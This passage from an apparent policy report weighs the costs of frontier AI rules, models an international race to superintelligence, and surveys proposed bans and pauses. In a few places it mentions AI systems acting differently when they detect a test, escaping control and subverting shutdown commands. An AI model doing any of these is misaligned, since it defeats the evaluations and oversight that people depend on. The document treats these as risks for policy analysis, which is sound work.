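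Anthropic made a similar argument when it supported California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the company's warning that, without such a law, AI laboratories might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Young disagreed that companies needed this help. He took Anthropic's decision to submit its Claude Mythos model to AISI for testing as a sign that developers already have a commercial incentive to be safe. But one company's decision does not show that its rivals would do the same under pressure.

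### How far the GDPR evidence applies to frontier developers

The GDPR harmed young, small companies most. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company with five employees needs roughly the same legal advice as one with five hundred. A law that covers only a few very large developers avoids most of this problem. The main barrier to a start-up building a frontier model is the cost of compute.

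The GDPR also threatened companies' advertising revenue. Just over two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, which is worth more when developers can use personal data to target it. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. By contrast, a law that requires AI developers to test a model and publish the results still lets them sell it, unless the tests reveal a danger that needs fixing.

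The finding about foreign investors is more relevant to AI. European start-ups that build products on other companies' models are young, handle a lot of data and often need American money, like the companies that suffered most after 2018. If AI rules deter investment, these start-ups will probably lose funding before OpenAI or Google does.

Whether companies move abroad depends partly on what triggers a rule. The GDPR applied to American developers with European customers, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters from Berlin to San Francisco. Similarly, a company can escape rules on selling an AI model only by giving up the market, which large companies are often reluctant to do. Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, told the Lords that Google had responded to binding British rules on search by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide.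 A national limit on training models would be easier to escape, because a developer could train its model in another country.

### What the rules for frontier models cost

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have further safety and security duties, as the think tank interface explains. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are classed as posing systemic risk by default.

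The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers extra testing by the developer, outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. Together these cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for a model trained with 10^26. The percentage falls because a model trained with 100 times as much compute does not need 100 times as many testers.

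The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that differs from the final law. It compared this cost with the full price of the chips, although a developer can use the same chips for several models. But even if the true investment in GPT-4 was only a tenth of the nonprofit's €457 million estimate, compliance would have added a little over 2%.

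Models have since become much more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The highest cost estimated by The Future Society would add about 0.5% to a $300 million run. Final training runs are also only a small part of what developers spend. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for roughly $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is about €1.4 million every 20 minutes.

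SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

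Anthropic told the legislature that these requirements would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the added cost should be small. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how much work a similar bill, the RAISE Act, would create for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is a weak method, and Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. But even at the highest salary in The Future Society's calculations, about €425,000 a year, 2,810 hours would cost only around €600,000.

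New York later brought its law closer to California's and adopted the same $500 million threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That should save companies some of the cost of following different state rules, a common complaint about American AI regulation.

Complying with SB 53 costs little, partly because the law does not require much. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The EU's penalties are much larger. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also evaluate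 models and restrict access to the European market.

These powers could cost a developer far more than the paperwork does. If a regulator held back a finished model for a month, the developer would lose a month of sales while competitors caught up. None of the estimates includes this loss. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, so it is too early to observe how it will use these powers.

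Large developers have so far not acted as if the rules were intolerable. Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of the RAISE Act, point out in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic, which is based in California, has increased its compute spending about fourfold a year and did not stop when the state's SB 53 took effect. Spending might have grown even faster without the rules, but any effect they had was too small to stop one of the fastest expansions in the industry.

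### The dispute over small developers

If a law exempts small developers, its compliance costs are unlikely to shield large companies from competition with them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations instead objected that California's SB 53 ignored the risks from smaller developers, and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a powerful model.

A revenue threshold spares start-ups but may exempt a dangerous model built by a small company. A threshold based only on what a model can do would cover that model, but could give a small company the same duties as Google. California compromised by letting developers below its revenue threshold publish a much shorter report. This compromise will become harder to defend as models become cheaper to train and more small companies can build dangerous ones.

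### Rules for everyday AI products

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" products affect a much larger and more varied group of companies. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, where a mistake can seriously harm someone even if the AI is simple. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% of development costs.

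Much of the gap seems to depend on whether a company already has a quality management system. In 2021, the Commission estimated the cost of setting one up at roughly €330,000, about a quarter of the $1.42 million that the median EU company raised in a deal in Jia and colleagues' data. For a small start-up, an expense of that size could determine whether a product is worth launching.

| Rules | Companies that pay | Estimated direct cost |
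|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk products | Many companies, including small ones | €23,850–€40,400 per system, or up to €400,000 in some estimates |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers of general-purpose models | €0.8–€1.4 million per model, under the 2023 draft |
| New York's RAISE bill, as of June 2025 | Developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train | 1,070–2,810 hours of work in the first year |
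| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Little beyond existing practice, according to Anthropic |

High costs also give companies a reason to design products that technically fall outside the rules, a practice *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls "avoision". The public then gets less protection, and engineers waste effort working around legal boundaries.

The EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A government worried about start-ups could deliberately make the same distinction, applying light rules to ordinary products and strict rules to the few companies at the frontier. Critics who cite the GDPR studies to oppose frontier rules, and supporters who cite frontier developers' huge budgets to defend the high-risk rules, both apply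 evidence about one group of companies to the other.

### Delayed releases in Europe

European users have waited longer for some AI products. Apple launched Apple Intelligence on American iPhones in October 2024 but did not offer it on iPhones in the EU until the following spring. Meta paused the EU launch of its AI assistant in summer 2024 and released it there in March 2025.

Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, while Meta paused after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train AI on people's public posts. Rules on frontier safety, which had not yet taken effect, caused neither delay. Apple's later release also added several European languages, so some of the wait may have been unrelated to the law. These cases show that European regulation as a whole can delay consumer products by months, but they are poor evidence about the effects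 of a safety test for a frontier model.

### Whether trust increases use

People can use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. About 70% thought regulation was necessary. People may well want safeguards, but many are using AI without waiting for them.

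Something similar happened with personal data. Jia and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 91% of respondents felt they had lost control over how companies collected and used their information. Yet the number of people using Android phones rose from 2 billion in May 2017 to 2.5 billion in May 2019. If distrust kept people away from technology as reliably as the trust argument implies, fewer people should have started using these phones.

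Studies of behaviour give mixed results. The economist Catherine Tucker ran a randomised field experiment, summarised by Jia and colleagues, on a website that gave users more control over their personal information. Users became more likely to click on personalised advertisements. They were randomly shown either a personalised or a generic advertisement, but the website itself introduced the new controls partway through the experiment. The result suggests that a safeguard can increase use, though something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the rise.

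By contrast, a study of online businesses found that after the GDPR, recorded page views at EU companies fell by 7.5% and recorded conversions, such as purchases, by 12.5%. The true fall was probably smaller, because people who refused tracking may have kept visiting and buying without being counted. But the figures show no sign that stronger privacy rights brought a surge of new customers.

American hospitals also became less likely to adopt electronic medical records when states restricted the release of patients' information. Amalia Miller and Tucker, the economists who studied this, estimated that a 10% increase in adoption can prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. A rule meant to protect patients may therefore have led to more infant deaths. The rule probably failed to increase adoption because hospitals, not patients, decide whether to buy the systems, and it made the systems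 less useful to hospitals.

The trust argument is more plausible for businesses that could be liable for an AI system's mistakes. A bank that uses AI to approve loans needs to know who is responsible if the system discriminates, and clear rules could make the bank more willing to buy one. None of these studies tested this directly. A government could test it by introducing an independent safety certificate in some industries before others and comparing how quickly companies adopted AI.

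### Why trust in today's products is not enough

Even if safeguards greatly increased AI use, this would not show that anyone should build superintelligence. People learn to trust a product by using it or watching others use it. A hospital, for example, can compare an AI system's readings of thousands of scans with the patients' later diagnoses. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and a good record from much weaker systems may not carry over, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

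Trust can also increase without any improvement in safety. In Tucker's experiment, users clicked more because they felt more in control, although the website had not changed how advertisers used their data. A reassuring label could similarly make people more willing to use an AI product that is no safer. A government that judged its AI policy by public confidence or sales might therefore miss a growing danger.

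People can also usually decide for themselves whether to trust a product. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can refuse to use it, and a company that distrusts an AI supplier can find another. But even people who had never used AI could not opt out of a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Customers' willingness to buy is therefore not a substitute for the consent of everyone else who would bear the risk.

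Greater trust could even bring superintelligence sooner, because sales of today's models help pay for the next ones. People who think developers will be able to control a superintelligence would welcome this, but those who doubt it would want separate limits on what developers may build with the money.

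## Rivalry between states and the argument against stopping alone

Some people who accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic still oppose a halt because they expect other countries to keep building it. In the Lords debate of January 2026, according to Hansard, Neville-Jones said that the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and would probably obstruct others. Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, thought a moratorium could not be enforced.

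The argument against stopping alone can be set out as follows.

1. Other countries will keep trying to build superintelligence.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage over the rest.
3. A country could hide such a project, so nobody could trust an agreement to stop.
4. Therefore a country that stops makes things worse.

The third premise matters only for a joint halt, since a rival that has not agreed to stop can build openly. The second premise assumes that the winner can control what it builds.

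### Whether others would continue

There is some evidence that rivals would continue if one state stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a halt. The institute pointed to an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

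But those plans were made while American companies were racing too, so they are weak evidence of what a rival would do if the leader in the race offered to stop. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would support slowing down if others did, and some of their Chinese counterparts may feel the same.

### Whether first place is decisive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no state could completely dominate a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

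Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the size of the lead may matter more than who is first. A country whose AI was at level 30 on some capability scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because a rival could steal a finished model or sabotage the data centre training the next one. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

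A small lead might still grow if AI sped up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question. The question has become more pressing now that AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

If finishing first is decisive, racing is also more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a nuclear-armed state that expected to be permanently at America's mercy would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

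### Whether a project could stay hidden

With current methods, a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman think other states would easily notice their construction, and could also monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

It is harder to know what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can often train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A government could therefore secretly switch a known site from one use to the other. Katzke and Futerman also accept that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less compute. DeepSeek's v3 model is a sign that this could happen, although it did not overtake the best models.

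The premise is therefore weak for a project that needs giant new data centres, but stronger for one that could use existing sites. Inspections and other verification methods might narrow the gap.

### Whether the winner would control it

An AI that could overpower the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop and test ways to control the system. A race makes this worse by drawing staff and money away from safety. After the break-ins of 2026, nobody can assume that the winner would keep control of its AI.

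Even a system that obeyed its operators could be dangerous, and an American victory in the race would not necessarily benefit democracy. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup easier.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

Supporters of racing reply that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of how much a racer can do for safety without losing the race.

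Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

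Each team lowers its safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. If there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or on complete safety if this is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is one half. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

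The table applies the model's formulas to four cases. The last three each change one assumption of the first.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, so skill matters more | 0% | 8% | 23% |

*Chance of disaster*

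In these cases, the race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. It is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because teams that know can see when cutting corners would be worth the risk. The main benefit of inspections is showing whether a rival is keeping its promise to stop. The model leaves this out because its teams cannot make such agreements, so its results do not mean that inspections are harmful.

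Unexpectedly, the model also implies that one of two teams could remove the danger by stopping alone, because the other would then be certain to win and would have no reason to neglect safety. But the team that stopped would lose to its rival. With five teams, one withdrawal would reduce the danger much less.

### A two-country example

In this invented example, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back.

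- If both hold back, each gets 8.
- If one races alone, it has a 90% chance of getting 10 while its rival gets 0.
- If both race, there is a 70% chance that each gets 5.
- The remaining chance, 10% or 30%, is a catastrophe that costs each country *L*.

A country that races alone can therefore expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1*L*, or 9 − 0.1*L*, while its rival can expect −0.1*L*. If both race, each can expect 3.5 − 0.3*L*. The table gives one country's expected result.

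| Cost of catastrophe (*L*) | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.8 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 7.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 |

When *L* is 5, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.5 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of −0.5 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 8 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

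When *L* is 12, a country does best by copying its rival. Holding back yields 8, against 7.8 for racing, if the rival also holds back, but −1.2, against −0.1 for racing, if the rival races. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back.

When *L* is 20, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because joining a race raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 30%. The game changes at *L* = 10 and again at *L* = 17.5.

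In the first two games, a country that stops alone makes itself worse off, but not the world as a whole. When *L* is 5, a country that withdraws from the race lowers its own result from 2 to −0.5, but raises the combined result from 4 to 8 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by two-thirds.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think the rivalry over superintelligence is a game of trust like the one at *L* = 12, and that verification could be enough for cooperation even if it is far from perfect. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two figures.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too.

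The two-country example is less encouraging. At *L* = 12 a country needs to be about 85% sure of its rival, because it loses much more by trusting wrongly than it gains by trusting rightly. At *L* = 15 it needs to be only 50% sure. Imperfect verification is therefore enough only if both governments think a race is very dangerous.

### Whether greater danger always deters

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects a country's choice between racing and waiting, because both countries suffer it whoever causes it. In the two-country example, this would be true if the risk were 30% whether one country raced or both did. A country facing a racing rival would then have an expected loss of 0.3*L* either way, so it might as well compete for the prize.

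*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, makes the same assumption in its model. The model is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating first exceeds the shared risk, and a game of trust when the risk is greater. In both cases, accelerating is the best response to a rival that accelerates, so the model has no equivalent of the game at *L* = 20.

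Complete cancellation seems unlikely, because a second country in the race pressures the first to cut corners. But Tan's argument has some force when a country is far behind. If that country's withdrawal would barely slow the leader, it would do little to reduce the risk.

A government may also think that losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe. It then expects −*L* if it holds back while its rival races, and 3.5 − 0.3*L* if it races too, so racing is the better response however large *L* is. Joint restraint can still work when *L* is above 10, but only if each government trusts the other to hold back.

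### How beliefs decide which game is played

Governments act on their own estimates of *L*, since nobody can measure it. If one government's estimate is 5 and the other's is 12, the first will race, and the second will race too because it expects this. If the estimates are 12 and 20, both can safely hold back. Both governments must be convinced of the danger before they will hold back together, so a country with strong evidence of it usually gains by sharing that evidence with its rival.

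Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. If a state expected a payoff of 15 instead of 10 from racing alone and succeeding, it would be tempted to race alone whenever *L* was below 55. Officials who exaggerate the rewards of winning can therefore turn a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the stronger competitor usually wins. By their formulas, joint restraint is stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be at least 8.9 times as bad, each side should hold back whatever the other does. If the rivals are unequal, the leader may prefer to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it.

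They think governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the creation of AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. Two of the group belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Their evidence shows rising concern, but much of it is about scientists and voters, who do not decide whether a country races to build superintelligence.

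### The United States

Since 2025, the United States has mostly made policy as though it expects to win the AI race. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the policy as focused on American supremacy in a race with China.

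Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could pursue a general lead in AI without trying to be first to superintelligence, for example by using AI more widely across its economy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closer to proposing a true race in 2024, when it recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

After the break-ins of 2026, the administration added voluntary safeguards. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the findings. Trump called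 the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

Outside audits could reveal problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But the accord has no legal force, and none of these steps limits how fast a company develops AI. The signatories also disagree about the danger. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

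Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress for binding rules. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
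| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is precautionary because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. But that approval would come late if the main danger is a model that a company is already using internally to build its successor. Evaluators inside companies could notice this use sooner, although most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence outright.

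### China and the European Union

China's stated position is that AI should remain "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the phrase from China's account of Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in November. This position allows China to build superintelligence if its leaders believe they could control it.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According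 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

These controls could help keep dangerous technology away from criminals and could also protect China's position in the race. They restrict exports but do not slow development inside China.

The European Union has few frontier developers, so its influence comes mainly from its market. The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which helps companies that sell everyday AI products. It did not relax the rules for general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to superintelligence. But European rules cannot stop a developer from training a model elsewhere and keeping it out of Europe.

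### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and that the two countries will also have a channel for AI incidents.

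Despite its name, the dialogue could be about any kind of AI. The White House said the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

The incident channel may be more useful, because it could give both governments the same evidence of danger. If each learned promptly when the other's systems escaped control, their estimates of *L* might move closer together. This depends on honest reporting, and a government in a race has reasons to hide its failures and its progress.

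The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but they did not settle on a definition.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a rule could reduce the risk that a machine's mistake starts a war, but it would not limit the development of superintelligence,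 which is happening mainly in civilian companies.

BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. These restrictions might slow China's progress and so give American developers more time for safety work. But Chinese officials could take the restrictions as a sign that the United States still means to win the race, and so be less likely to believe an American promise to hold back.

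## Bans, pauses and slower development

A promise to hold back AI development means little unless it specifies which activities stop, what triggers the stop and what ends it. Proposals for restraint take five main forms.

### Five forms of restraint

A permanent ban forbids superintelligence itself and ends only if lawmakers repeal it. Sanders and Casar have proposed one for the United States, and the nonprofit ControlAI has drafted another for the United Kingdom.

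A conditional prohibition forbids the same thing, but only until stated conditions are met. The best-known example is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed. Its two conditions are broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is very short and does not assign anyone to decide whether either condition is met. Researchers disagree so widely about the risk that a scientific consensus could take decades.

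A fixed pause stops a defined activity for a set time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed, but the leading developers kept training. It is easy to check when a fixed pause is due to end, but it can end even if nobody has made AI safer.

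In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models are so informative that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

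Pacing slows development without stopping it, for example by making companies wait before they use a new model in their own research. Licensing by capability lets a developer pass each threshold once a regulator accepts its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute now favours a version of such licensing. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), calls for companies to need a licence before they develop a system and another before they release it, and for a halt to recursive self-improvement.

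| Form | What it restricts | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | The law takes effect | Repeal |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Building superintelligence | The prohibition takes effect | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Fixed pause | Training systems above a set level, such as GPT-4 | An agreed start date | An agreed end date |
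| Pacing | The speed of development | Often the arrival of a more capable model | A waiting period runs out, then restarts with the next model |
| Licensing by capability | Training or releasing a model above a threshold | A model reaches the threshold, or its developer expects it to | A regulator approves the safeguards |

Red lines can be part of a ban, a pause or slower development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Such red lines restrict conduct, so they could permit a superintelligence that never crossed them. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

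### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill from the nonprofit ControlAI in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is far more specific than the public statements.

Clause 3 defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids any dispute about which humans to compare AI with, but it departs from the usual meaning. A hacking system that could disable military and police networks might qualify even if it could do nothing else.

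Nobody can safely wait for a finished system before applying that definition, so most of the bill concerns precursors:

- **Resources (clauses 4 and 12).** The home secretary must list compute as a precursor resource. Designated suppliers must record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
- **Skills (clause 5).** The four listed skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. An ability counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
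- **Accelerants (clause 6).** This covers automated AI research in which a system shapes the goals, designs or methods and nobody has approved them before each material stage.

Clause 7 would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally, to help someone else do so, or to show reckless disregard for the risk of either. Deliberately making a material improvement in one of the four skills would count as helping. Intending some benefit or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. Clause 9 would forbid deploying or operating a superintelligence, and clause 14 would make autonomous AI research an offence in itself.

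Clause 13 would affect many more developers. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions against accidentally improving the four skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. Ministers would also have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the risk, and review that explanation at least every six months.

Individuals who broke the main prohibitions could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its models. The ban on autonomous research carries the same penalties and is the most likely to affect developers immediately. The AI-led research already under way at Anthropic would probably be lawful in Britain only if people approved the goals and methods at every important stage.

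The bill would also let the government act early. Clause 25 would let inspectors test a system without the company watching, making it harder for a developer to prepare its models for the test. Clause 29 would let the home secretary order a company to pause an activity for up to six months if a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. The order could be renewed, and the company need not have broken any law.

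Clause 32 requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, and clause 33 requires the government to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. A government could comply with both clauses without securing a treaty. The domestic ban would start three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Besides its permanent ban, the American bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down.

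| | UK bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI able to overcome the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Limits on earlier systems | Ban on autonomous AI research and on deliberately improving four skills | Temporary pause, then approval before deployment |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
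| Penalty for companies | At least £18 million or 10% of turnover as the maximum fine, and destruction of models | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a worldwide ban | Policy of seeking agreements and using export controls |

The American bill would matter more if it passed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of Google's AI infrastructure are in the United States. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. But Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

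### Slowing down voluntarily

Hassabis's conditional support for a pause does not commit Google DeepMind to anything while its rivals continue. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Hassabis has also cautiously supported a weaker proposal, Amodei's September call for the leading companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's call.

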